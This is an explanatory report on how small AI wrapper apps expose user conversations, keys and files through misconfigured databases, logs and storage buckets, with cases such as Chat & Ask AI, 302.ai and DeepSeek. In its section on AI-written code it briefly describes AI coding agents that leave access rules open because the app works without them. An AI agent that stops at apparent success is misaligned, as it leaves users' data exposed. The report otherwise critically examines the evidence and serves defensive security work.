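# Exposed Databases, Leaked Keys and Open Logs in Small AI Applications

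## What is a small AI application made of, and where does it keep user data?

A wrapper app mainly passes its users' requests to an AI model run by another company, the model provider. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models over the internet. The wrapper's developer, often a very small team, adds a screen to type into, user accounts, payments, storage for the conversations and sometimes a specialty such as homework help or diet advice. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Sensor Tower count of 17 billion downloads by 2025 for all apps containing a language model, including those that aren't wrappers. That was about 13% of all mobile app downloads.

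Security researchers have repeatedly found user data and credentials from small AI applications open to anyone. The exposure usually comes from ordinary parts of the software, such as a database, a log, a storage folder or a secret copied into the app, and rarely from the model.

### The parts

The client is the part a user sees, such as a phone app or a web page. It runs on the user's device, so a user can inspect its code and watch what it sends. Developers should assume that nothing inside a client stays secret.

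In the simplest design, the client sends each request straight to the model provider, but more often a server sits between them. Gao and colleagues tested free iPhone apps from the US App Store and sorted 282 of them by design. Of these, 60 called the provider directly, 67 went through a rented cloud platform, and 155 went through a server that the developer maintained. The researchers picked these 282 because outsiders could misuse the apps' access to a model. The app sent a key or token that the researchers could reuse in 190 cases, and the other 92 apps relied on a server that asked for no credential. The split may differ among more secure apps.

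Many small teams rent a hosted backend, a service that provides a database, login and storage. Google's Firebase and its competitor Supabase are common choices. The app on the user's phone queries the database directly, which appeals to developers because they write little or no server code. Access rules keep users out of each other's records by setting who may read or write each one. Supabase calls these rules row-level security.

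Supabase's *Securing your data* explains that each app carries a "publishable key", which identifies the project and is not a secret. Exposing this key is safe only if the developer has turned on the access rules, because the database then checks each request against those rules and the user's identity. A separate secret key skips the rules, and Supabase warns developers never to let it leave the server.

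An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer to a service. The wrapper's developer gets one from the model provider, and anyone who has it can run the model on the developer's account. These keys work until the developer revokes them.

A session token is a credential that an app's server issues to one user after login, so that the phone doesn't have to send a password with every request. It is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed string that contains its issuer, permissions and expiry time. Ideally it expires soon, for example within an hour.

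Possession of either one is enough. In the words of Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, someone who replays a stolen token or key is "effectively logged in". (Okta sells login services.)

Uploaded files go to a storage bucket, a folder on a cloud company's machines with its own access rules. Logs are the records that software writes as it runs, and developers read them when something breaks. A prompt store is any place that keeps prompts and replies, such as a chat history or a debugging log.

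Apps that answer questions about documents usually add a vector database, which stores embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The database usually keeps the original text beside each embedding, and it finds the embeddings closest to a query. Looking up relevant text in this way and giving it to the model along with the user's question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

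The system prompt is the developer's hidden instructions, sent to the model with each request. It makes a general-purpose model behave like a diet coach, for example. If an app calls the provider directly, the phone sends the system prompt and the API key in the same request, so anyone who can read that request can read both.

The last part is the router, which only some wrappers use. It receives prompts and forwards them to one of several model providers, so a developer can switch models without rebuilding the app. OpenRouter is one such service.

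### One message and its copies

Suppose a user of a hypothetical small wellness app writes that they have had panic attacks before work since getting a new manager, attaches a doctor's letter as a PDF, and asks whether the letter would support a request for leave. The app has every part described above, though many real apps lack some of them.

The app first saves the user's message and PDF in its local history on the phone. The phone also stores a session token from when the user logged in some days ago. The app then sends the PDF to the storage bucket and writes the message into the chat-history table of the hosted backend.

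Next, the developer's server extracts the text from the PDF, splits it into passages and sends each passage to a model provider to get its embedding. This is the first time the letter's text leaves the developer's systems, and it happens before any model has answered a question. The vector database stores the embeddings and the passages.

The server then assembles the request: the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, the passages of the letter that best match the question, and the question itself. A basic chat interface has no memory between requests, so the app sends the earlier turns again each time. Ten messages later, each request may still include the mention of panic attacks and text from the letter, and each log on the route stores another copy.

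How much those logs keep depends on defaults that differ between companies. Cloudflare runs a gateway that developers put between their app and a provider to track usage. According to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026), the gateway stores full prompts and replies unless the developer switches that off. OpenRouter records metadata such as token counts for each request but doesn't store prompts by default. The companies that run the models behind OpenRouter have their own policies. OpenRouter lists some that don't routinely keep anything, some that may keep prompts to prevent abuse, and some that keep them for a stated period and may train on them.

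The provider can store a request in several places. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. Its Responses API also stores each response for 30 days unless the developer opts out. Files, hosted vector stores and saved conversations stay until someone deletes them. With OpenAI's approval, a developer can use Zero Data Retention, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but does not cover files, hosted vector stores or saved conversations.

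Google offers developers a request log inside their own account, separate from its abuse logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* states that this log is on by default for one of its two main interfaces, and for the other in projects created on or after October 26, 2026. A developer who never opens the settings page will therefore have a full store of prompts in their account, perhaps without knowing it.

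The reply travels back along the same route, and the app adds it to the chat history. By then the message or the letter exists in roughly these places:

| Copy | Who holds it | What guards it |
|---|---|---|
| Message, letter and reply on the phone | The user | The phone's lock |
| PDF in the storage bucket | Hosting company, in the developer's account | Access rules and the user's session token; the secret key skips the rules |
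| Message and reply in the chat history | Hosting company, in the developer's account | The same |
| Passages of the letter with their embeddings | Vector database company, or the developer | A database key or password, if the developer set one |
| Debugging logs | The developer, or a logging company | The log service's login, if the developer set one |
| Gateway or router logs, if switched on | The gateway or router company | The developer's login or API key there |
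| Request log and stored responses | Model provider, in the developer's account | The developer's login or API key |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Model provider | The provider's internal controls |

Database backups would add more copies. Only the two backend rows depend on the user's own credential. Apart from the phone, the rest depend on secrets that the developer or another company holds, and the user cannot inspect any of them. Deleting the conversation in the app clears the chat history if the developer implemented deletion correctly. Each of the other copies has to be deleted separately or expire under a time limit that somebody has set.

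### Why the copies are so revealing

A shopping app's database holds addresses and orders, but people tell chatbots far more, and at greater length. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users, who requested their own histories under European data-protection law and donated them. Each person donated an average of about 460 conversations, covering nearly two years.

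Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%. Mental health made up another 5.7%. Users revealed personal data in 35% of conversations, most often locations, facts about family and friends, health information, business or project details, and personal views and feelings.

These were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, and a language model labeled the personal data with 79% accuracy on a hand-checked sample. ChatGPT is also not a wrapper. A wrapper that offers companionship or health advice probably collects a more sensitive mix of data than this, though that can't be determined from this study.

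Attachments make things worse because they can contain sensitive documents. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which users had provided medical records and payslips, so the doctor's letter in the example is not unusual.

A reader of a leaked conversation can also work out things that the user never stated. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 simulated chats in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took profiles from a US national health survey and had one model play each person talking to a chatbot. Another model then read the transcript and guessed 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and counseling history. Its first guesses recovered a third of the average profile from a single chat.

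The simulated users mentioned about as many attributes as clients in real counseling transcripts (9.03 versus 9.11), but they brought up their mental health conditions more often and their age and sex less often. The overall number of attributes is therefore believable, but the figures for psychiatric details are probably too high and those for demographic details too low.

People seem to regard their chatbot conversations as private. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, above the contents of their email but below phone conversations. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person. US law holds clinicians to a duty of confidentiality that does not apply to chatbot companies, and a court can subpoena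 the conversations.

### Exposure and breach

An exposure is data or a service that outsiders could reach, whether or not anyone did. A breach is an exposure or intrusion with evidence that an outsider took or used something. If the wellness app's storage bucket had no access rules for a month, the doctor's letter was exposed for that month, and the exposure would be a breach if a copy of the letter then turned up for sale.

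Press reports often blur the two. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), for example, speaks of a "major data breach" at the wrapper Chat & Ask AI, although the only outsider it describes reading the database is the researcher who found the hole and reported it. Exposure is the better word for that, at least until someone shows that a less friendly visitor got there first. (European law draws the line elsewhere and counts any unauthorized access to personal data as a breach.)

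A developer who says there is no evidence of misuse may have no record of who read the database. Without that record, there would be no evidence even if someone had misused the data.

### How researchers find these failures

Researchers rely on four main methods, and the method goes a long way toward deciding what a published number means.

An internet scan contacts a large number of addresses and records which ones respond. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a scan by Mysterium VPN, which sells a privacy service. The scan found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the open internet, of which 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the server requires before it responds. Scans can cover many machines, but they reveal little about who owns a machine, whether it holds real users' data or a hobbyist's experiment, or whether anyone else has accessed it.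 They also tend to miss faulty hosted backends, because these are meant to be publicly reachable and the fault is in their access rules.

Other researchers inspect the app file. They download the app, decompile it into roughly readable code and search for strings that look like keys. This is easy with Android apps. Apple encrypts iPhone apps, so inspecting them requires a jailbroken phone. File inspection shows what the developer shipped to every user, including which hosted backend the app uses. It cannot show whether a key still works, and it misses any key that the app fetches from a server after it starts.

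Intercepting an app's traffic catches that last kind. Gao and colleagues routed the traffic of their own test phones through a computer that could decrypt it, typed a test prompt into each app and recorded the request that went out. They then resent each request once with harmless text to see whether the server accepted it. Hiding a key inside the app's code does not protect against this, because the key has to appear in the request when the app uses it.

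The team could not intercept traffic from 85 of its 444 apps, and it had already excluded 318 candidates because of paywalls, registration barriers or a requirement that users supply their own API key. Traffic from a phone also reveals nothing about the logs or the vector database behind the developer's server.

Canary tokens are fake secrets that researchers plant to detect theft. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers seeded with files that appear to contain credentials for Amazon's cloud. When a thief tries to use these credentials, it triggers an alert.

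Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, applied the idea to prompts on behalf of Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Dragos team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained its own web link and a set of fake Amazon credentials tied to an empty account, so any use of a credential could be traced to its prompt.

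A canary credential is the only one of the four methods that detects an outsider using what they found. A thief who reads the prompts but doesn't use the credentials triggers no alert, so the absence of alerts is weak evidence of safety. An alert also shows only when the secret was used, which may be long after it was stolen.

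## How do strangers come to read the database behind an AI app?

A conventional app keeps its database behind a server. The server identifies the sender of each request and retrieves only the records that person may see, so outsiders never reach the database itself. A hosted backend such as Firebase or Supabase removes that server, so its database needs a public internet address.

Tools that write whole apps have made this design very common. One is Lovable, a Swedish service that turns a plain-English description into a working app. ML6's *The Anatomy of a Lovable App* (2026) describes these apps as screens connected directly to a Supabase database.

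Anyone can copy the publishable key out of an app's code, so only the access rules protect the records. Supabase runs each query under a role, which is "anonymous" if the sender has no session token and "authenticated" if the sender has one. It checks whether that role may use the table at all, then applies row-level security, which limits the rows that the sender may read or change. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, the usual failure is that the developer lets the anonymous role use a table but sets no row rules, so strangers can read rows that the developer never meant to show.

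The wellness app from the previous section might have any of these rules on its chat table:

| Rule on the chat table | Who can read the message about panic attacks |
|---|---|
| Row-level security off | Anyone who copies the public key from the app |
| Open to everyone until a set date | Anyone who copies the public key, until that date |
| Any logged-in user | Anyone who creates an account |
| Only the user whose ID is on the row | That user |

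From inside the app, all four look the same, because the app requests only the current user's chats. A stranger who writes a different query gets everyone's. A rule that is too strict breaks the app at once, and the developer fixes it the same day, but developers rarely hear about a rule that is too loose until a researcher writes to them.

### How the rules go wrong

Firebase offers new projects a "test mode" so that developers can start without writing any rules. According to Intelligibberish's *99% of AI Chat Apps Are Leaking Your Data*, test mode lets anyone read and write everything for 30 days. Intelligibberish is a small site that compiles other people's findings, so its figures deserve some caution. After 30 days the permission lapses and the app stops working. A database left in test mode should therefore close on its own, so long exposures probably come from developers who push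 the date back or write a permanently open rule to get the app working again. Intelligibberish also reports that an open Firebase backend at Cal AI, a calorie-counting app, exposed the health data of 3.2 million users.

In most consumer apps, a rule that admits any logged-in user keeps out only people who haven't created an account. Being logged in means only that the backend has issued the sender a session token, and these apps issue one to anyone who signs up. According to Intelligibberish, the AI toy maker Bondu had a version of this problem, in which anyone with a Gmail account could gain administrator access to children's chat transcripts.

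The same mistake can occur in a company's own systems. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* covers a researcher's claim from April 2026 that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' source code, login credentials and chat histories. The servers reportedly did not properly check whether a user was allowed to access the project they requested.

Row-level security can also be off altogether. Intelligibberish reports that Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, never turned it on, exposing 4.75 million records, including email addresses, the agents' messages and API tokens. The tokens make this worse than an ordinary leak of messages, because anyone holding an agent's token can generally act as that agent.

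Turning on row-level security does not guarantee protection either. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a researcher's account of flaws in apps made with Lovable, describes a test of Linkable, a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained. The rules worked for logged-in users, but when the researcher sent the same request without the login credential, the database treated the sender as anonymous and applied no restriction. The researcher could read everything and insert a new record. Testing with a second account would have missed this flaw, and testing without an account misses the flaw in an "any logged-in user" rule, so a developer has to test both ways to catch both.

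As the Linkable test shows, a bad rule can let strangers write as well as read. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an app made with Lovable for setting exams and managing grades, which let anyone change grades and delete accounts without logging in. The app also exposed the data of more than 18,000 users.

### Chat & Ask AI

The largest documented case involves Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper that lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Codeway, a Turkish company founded in 2020, develops the app and claims it has more than 50 million users.

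In January 2026 an independent security researcher who goes by Harry gained access to the app's Firebase database. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* draws on Harry's account and on emails the outlet viewed. Harry reported access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and extracted a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages to analyze. Harry's totals come to about 12 messages per user, against about 17 in the sample, which is close enough to make them believable. Most of these people had probably tried the app a few times and stopped using it.

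Even a few exposed messages can do harm. Some users had asked the chatbot for painless ways to kill themselves and for help writing suicide notes. Others had asked how to make methamphetamine or hack apps. Each user's file contained their complete chat history with timestamps, the name they had given the chatbot, their settings, and the model they had picked. Malwarebytes adds that the exposure included data from users of Codeway's other apps.

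Press accounts disagree about whether a stranger needed to log in to read the Chat & Ask AI database. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* attributes the exposure to rules set to public, which would let anyone in without a password, and Malwarebytes gives much the same explanation. 404 Media reports that Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, who could then reach the app's storage.

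404 Media's account is more reliable because the outlet drew on the researcher and the emails, while Malwarebytes and Hackread describe a common kind of Firebase error in general terms. By its account, reading the database technically required a login, which anyone could create for themselves. In practice this differs little from an open database, but a scanner that only tries anonymous requests would have reported Chat & Ask AI as safe.

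Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January, and the company reportedly fixed the problem in all its apps within hours. Such a quick fix is consistent with an error in a few lines of settings. No one has established how long the database was open before that, and Hackread points out that it is hard to tell afterwards whether anyone else copied the data.

### The scans of iPhone apps

Harry then built a tool to look for the same kind of fault in other apps. The press has reported two very different results, 103 of 200 apps and 196 of 198.

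Malwarebytes and Hackread both report that Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the fault in 103 of them. Together, those 103 apps exposed tens of millions of files. Neither outlet explains how Harry chose the 200 or describes them as AI apps, though Intelligibberish does call them AI apps. Nothing suggests that they were a random sample of the App Store, and a researcher who has just found a hole in a chatbot wrapper will naturally look next at similar apps. If the sample had been random, the true rate across the App Store would very likely be between 45% and 58%.

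The second figure, 196 of 198, probably comes from Firehound, a public registry Harry runs to warn users about affected apps. He removes an app once its developer confirms a fix, so nearly every app on the list will be affected. Intelligibberish presents the figure as the failure rate of a separate study, without naming the study or its method, and puts the exposed data at 406 million records from 18 million users. That is fewer users than Harry counted in Chat & Ask AI alone, so the two counts cannot describe the same apps at the same time. Neither number supports the headline "99% of AI chat apps".

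Neither set is a random sample. The 103 of 200 result shows that many cases of the fault are easy to find, but it can't be used to estimate how common the fault is among AI apps or iPhone apps generally.

### Two surveys of Supabase databases

Two larger surveys came out in the autumn of 2026. Both looked at Supabase, and security companies conducted both.

UpGuard, which sells tools for monitoring the security of companies and their suppliers, published the first on 23 September. Its researchers started with about 300,000 websites that showed signs of using Supabase. Abbi Labs, which sells scans for this problem, says on its sales page, *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, that UpGuard made the list by combining two sources. BuiltWith records which technologies websites use, and Google's Chrome UX Report covers sites that enough Chrome users visit.

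For each site, the researchers took the public key from the page's code and asked the database for a table with a common name. They could read tables in 16,326 databases, or about 5% of the sites. A little over half of those databases, 9,104, exposed personal data, though the larger number has been widely misreported as the total that did.

Even the 9,104 is an inference, because UpGuard did not download the contents of all these databases and mostly judged by the names of tables and fields, as Antipov reports. A field called "email" might contain real addresses or a developer's test entries. Smaller numbers of databases appeared to hold passwords or login tokens, and a few had fields that looked like card details. The test could also miss a database whose only readable table had an unusual name, or one that admitted any logged-in user. It would not detect the kind of fault found in Chat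 & Ask AI.

The researchers looked more closely at a few databases to confirm that the problem affected real people. A service for creators of adult content had exposed 65,467 user records, with names, dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment information, plus more than 100,000 private messages. A relocation service for people moving to Canada had exposed almost 5,000 client records, with 884 of the passwords in plain text. A database linked to an African country's consular service exposed the personal data and addresses of 25,000 people. UpGuard notified the owners when it had confirmed a serious exposure. Supabase has since tightened its defaults for new tables, but existing tables keep their old permissions.

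Few of these examples are AI wrapper apps. The survey covers websites that use Supabase, whatever their purpose and whether people or AI wrote them. It is relevant to wrappers because many small teams rent the same backend and can make the same mistake.

The second survey covers one AI building tool, Lovable. Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, worked on it with the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which published the results in early November. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the main counts. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They examined only the 34,545 that used Supabase, and 24,664 of those sent database records to the browser on the first visit, with no login.

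Sending records to a visitor who hasn't logged in is often fine. A restaurant's website, for example, has to send its menu to everyone. So the researchers made further read-only requests with the same public key and looked at what came back. They found email addresses on 7,403 of the 24,664 sites (30%). Crissy Field says this is not a confirmed leak rate either, because some addresses are public contact details or test data.

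To reach the figure of about 4,000 leaking apps, the researchers then ran an automatic classifier over the data and kept the sites it flagged as sensitive with at least 85% confidence, according to *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026). The 15.9% that Ganglani reports must be a share of the 24,664 sites that sent records without a login, which gives 3,921. Ganglani describes it as a share of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but 15.9% of those 34,545 apps would be almost 5,500.

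The choice of denominator changes the story a good deal:

- 4,000 of 159,041 is 2.5%, a percentage that treats about 124,000 projects as safe although nobody examined them. Some of these use Lovable's own built-in database, which the researchers skipped.
- As a share of the 34,545 Supabase projects, the classifier's count comes to about 11%. This is the most useful of the three, since it covers the apps that the researchers actually checked.
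- The 15.9% applies only to sites that had already sent some records to an anonymous visitor.

The percentages don't apply to Lovable apps in general, because the apps in Common Crawl are not representative. For example, an internal tool that nobody links to is less likely to be in a web archive. The classifier will also have made mistakes, and a confidence threshold of 85% does not mean that 85% of its positives are right.

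Cornelißen's examples of the exposed data include more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, 280,000 emails from one company to its customers, and over 1,000 records with passport numbers. Ganglani writes of passport scans, which would be worse. There were also contracts, invoices and photos. The researchers did not download whole databases, so the real amounts may be larger. One of them wrote on the forum Hacker News that anybody with a moderate understanding of the web could repeat the work. Crissy Field did not publish the exact errors, to avoid giving out instructions. It sells security audits, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

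Lovable told *Handelsblatt* that the whole industry has this problem. Its documentation says users are responsible for making sure their app is secure enough for its purpose. The company took a similar position in 2025, when a researcher's scan led to an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own data. According to a social media post reproduced on the same page, the researcher had found 170 exposed databases in 1,645 Lovable apps. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* quotes a softer statement from Lovable after it added security features: "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

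Lovable's legal point may be sound, but it puts a heavy burden on the customer. People choose Lovable because they can't program, and a customer who has never heard of row-level security can't check it.

### Does AI-written code cause the problem?

UpGuard's researchers attribute much of the exposure to apps made by AI coding agents, according to Loupia (2026) in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. This is plausible because, as Antipov describes, an agent can create the tables, connect the app to them and get everything working without setting restrictions for each role. Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables that a person creates in its dashboard, but agents often create tables by other routes, which may skip that protection. Loose rules don't keep an app from working, so an agent that stops once the app works can leave them in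 place.

Vendors' scans find many flaws in AI-built apps. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) found at least one flaw in 1,046 of 1,072 apps that used Supabase ("vibe coding" is programming by telling an AI what you want). The 98% is so high mostly because it counts flaws of every severity. About 82% of the 6,185 flaws were medium, low or informational, and 173 apps, or 16%, had a critical one. Intelligibberish cites a test by Veracode, which sells code scanning, in which language models used insecure code patterns 45% of the time.

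These numbers don't show whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code. To show that, someone would have to run the same test on similar apps by human developers, with the same backend. Symbiotic Security scanned only AI-built apps, and Veracode's 45% lacks a comparable figure for human-written code.

Asplund estimates in *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY* that AI coding agents now create more than 60% of new Supabase databases. If agents were exactly as careful as people, they would still create more than 60% of the newly exposed ones. Finding many AI-built apps among the exposed databases therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is to blame.

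The two autumn surveys can be compared only crudely. UpGuard found readable tables with signs of personal data on about 3% of its Supabase sites, while Crissy Field's classifier flagged 11% of Lovable's Supabase apps. The nearly fourfold gap hints that Lovable apps expose data more often than the average Supabase site, but it could easily come from differences between the surveys. The two firms used different tests, and UpGuard's list favored sites with real traffic, whose owners have had more time and more reason to fix things. UpGuard's list also contains many AI-built sites.

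Apps were already leaking data from unsecured databases in 2017, when the mobile security company Appthority found the problem on a large scale. IBTimes UK's *Thousands of smartphone apps have been found leaking your personal data* quotes Appthority's explanation that the cause was the developers' "failure to properly secure the back-end", not any code in the apps.

Two later studies, also from before ChatGPT, found the same thing in other apps. In 2021 Zimperium, another mobile security company, reported on apps that exposed personal data through badly configured cloud services, according to Tom's Guide. They included a Fortune 500 company's mobile wallet, a major online retailer and a major music service, so the mistake was not limited to beginners. In a three-month search in 2022, the security company Check Point found 2,113 mobile apps with open databases. Laptop Mag's *Your personal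 data is exposed to hackers* notes that an intruder would have needed only a browser.

Human developers also still make the mistake with Supabase. O'Reilly's *Avoiding Unwanted Data Manipulation and Undisclosed Exposures*, a chapter of a Supabase handbook, mentions an app, which the author came across while writing the book, that leaked all of its clients' personal data. The author blames careless database code and, more generally, the habit of pasting together pieces from Google, Stack Overflow or ChatGPT without understanding them.

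AI coding tools have most likely increased the number of exposed databases, because they let many more people publish an app with a database, including people who don't know that access rules exist. The surveys so far can't show whether an AI-built app is more likely to be exposed than one a beginner wrote by hand.

Some AI-built apps expose data because the apps themselves are public, not because of their access rules. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly reachable apps and other items that people had made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Red Access came across them while helping its customers look for employees' unauthorized use of AI. The people who made these apps may have thought of them as internal documents, but some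 of the tools made an app public unless its maker switched it to private. Search engines had indexed many of the apps, so a stranger could find one with an ordinary web search.

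## What do unsecured logs, prompt stores and file buckets give away?

Correct access rules on an app's chat table protect only that table, so the storage bucket and debugging log need their own protection. The log usually has one login for the whole team, and if that login is missing, a stranger can read every user's messages.

### Why apps keep whole prompts

AI apps often log the full text of what the user typed and what the model replied, whereas an ordinary website's log might record only that someone opened a page, and when.

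Developers log full prompts mainly for debugging. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer often can't reproduce a bad answer that a user reports. To work out what happened, they need the exact text the model received, including the system prompt and earlier turns.

Billing is another reason. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an app that sells credits has to track how many tokens each person uses. Billing requires only the count, but developers often save it in the same record as the conversation.

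Companies also have people read conversations to check quality or look for abuse. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents showing that contractors review the prompts and images people send to Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

Full logs can also help with security, because a developer who logs no text can't see what a thief does with a stolen key. Krebs on Security (2024) describes an investigation by the security company Permiso into thieves who used stolen Amazon cloud credentials to run language models. Amazon's logs leave out prompts and replies by default, and none of the victims had changed that setting. Permiso then deliberately leaked a key of its own with full logging on, and within minutes someone was using it for a sexual chat service.

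### How the stores become public

Apps that produce millions of log lines need a database that can search them quickly, such as Elasticsearch or ClickHouse. Developers normally keep this database on a private network that only their own machines can reach. It becomes public when someone gives the server an internet address, leaves the firewall open and sets no password. As with loose access rules, the app works the same whether or not the database is exposed. Elasticsearch turned on password protection by default only in version 8, released in 2022.

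Message queues can be open in the same way. In a queue such as Kafka, one part of an app posts messages and other parts collect them. Kafka keeps each message for a week by default, even after delivery, so an outsider who connects can read recent messages as well as live traffic.

Monitoring tools connect to these stores and let developers search logs and draw charts from a web page. The tools hold the database password, so if the page has no login, any visitor can read the logs, however strong that password is.

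Exposed storage buckets are easier to understand, because some of their files are meant to be seen. An image app has to show users their pictures, and the easiest way is to make the files public so that any browser can load them. A safer design keeps the files private and has the server issue links that expire after a few minutes. Public files are less dangerous if their names are long and random and the bucket doesn't let visitors list its contents, since a listing would reveal the names.

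Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also lets customers create sharing links for stored files, and a link can give access to more files than its creator intended. Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft's own AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes this way while sharing training data for image recognition. The files included passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data.

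Some buckets also let strangers change files. Trend Micro, which sells security software, examined an AI app that used an unsecured bucket for both its models and customer data. The app downloaded and ran the models automatically, so an attacker who replaced one could have infected users' devices.

### The 302.ai bucket

302.ai sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026 Cybernews, a security news site with its own research team, reported that it had found 17.6 million of the company's files in a public Azure storage bucket. Cybernews earns commissions on some of the security products it reviews.

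Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that images took up nearly 9 of the 22.72 terabytes, videos 7.7 and audio 5.6. The remaining files, about 2% of the total, included the most revealing material.

More than 144,000 of the files were chat logs. Each recorded the user's prompts, the replies, the model, the times and the number of tokens used, so anyone who opened a billing record could also read the conversation. Some users had given their date of birth, gender, contact details or home address. More than 26,000 ZIP files held conversation summaries, prompts, replies and the files that users had attached. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents, including research on developing language models and material that people seemed to have uploaded for private analysis.

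Some of the people in these files had probably never heard of 302.ai. The researchers found several logs from the customer-support chatbot of a prominent sex doll manufacturer, which they did not name. Customers would not normally learn from a support chat which company relayed their messages to a model. Unlike people who choose an app themselves, they could not avoid a careless wrapper by switching to another. Cybernews did not establish how many of the manufacturer's support chats were in the bucket.

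302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted the company. The Tech Times UK report doesn't include the date of the discovery, a statement from 302.ai, or how long the bucket was open. Cybernews thought the files were probably public by accident, but could not be certain. The providers whose models 302.ai resells were not at fault, because the files were in 302.ai's own storage.

The researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded the files. As with open databases, this is weak reassurance, because cloud storage services generally don't record every download unless the customer turns on logging. If 302.ai has such records, it would have to publish or at least describe them before anyone could rule out a breach.

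### Image and video apps

In an image app, the uploads are sensitive. Codeway, the company behind Chat & Ask AI, has also been linked to Video AI Art Generator & Maker, an Android app with more than 500,000 downloads that makes users' photos and videos look cinematic. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) reports that the app's Google Cloud bucket required no login and held 8.27 million files totaling more than 12 terabytes.

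Users had uploaded over 1.5 million of the images and 385,000 of the videos, so nearly a quarter of the files were private originals. Most of the rest were the AI's output. Cybernews, which also found the bucket, said it appeared to contain every upload since the app launched in June 2023.

The developers secured the bucket soon after Cybernews contacted them. The app's link to Codeway is less certain than the exposure. TechRadar reported in *Top Android AI photo and video editor exposes nearly two million user* that it could not find the app on the Play Store or on Codeway's website. If the link is right, the company made two mistakes that needed separate fixes, because Chat & Ask AI exposed its messages through Firebase's login settings and the video app's exposure came from a storage bucket.

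Two other image generators exposed people who may never have used them. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher who looks for open databases, found 1,099,985 records from a service called MagicEdit that were not protected by a password. *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) reports that nearly all the files in a limited sample were pornographic images. The title also mentions deepfakes and face swaps, which put one person's face on another's body. ExpressVPN, which sells a privacy service, published the report.

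Malwarebytes' *“Nudify” deepfakes stored unprotected online* (2025) covers a similar case at GenNomis, a South Korean service. Its open Amazon bucket held 93,485 images and data files, totaling 47.8 gigabytes. "Nudify" services turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The person in such a photo has no account, so the company can't warn them about an exposure.

File buckets at chatbot companies can hold identity papers. WotNot, which helps businesses build chatbots, left 346,381 files open in a Google Cloud bucket, including passports, medical records and CVs, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*. The bucket was closed more than two months after researchers first warned the company. Closing a bucket is usually quick, so the delay probably came from getting someone at the company to read the warning and act on it.

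### What logs add to a chat history

A chat history contains the messages between the user and the model. Logs often also contain messages between the app's machines, some of which can be used to get into other systems.

The best first-hand description comes from Wiz, which sells cloud security. In January 2025 its researchers looked at the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a ClickHouse database that anyone could use without a password. One table contained more than a million log entries, the earliest dated 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys, the names of internal services and details of how DeepSeek organized its files.

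The database also accepted commands from strangers. Depending on its settings, an attacker might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server itself. Wiz did not test this because its researchers limited themselves to listing what was there. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz announced the exposure on Wednesday, 29 January (Fortune, 2025).

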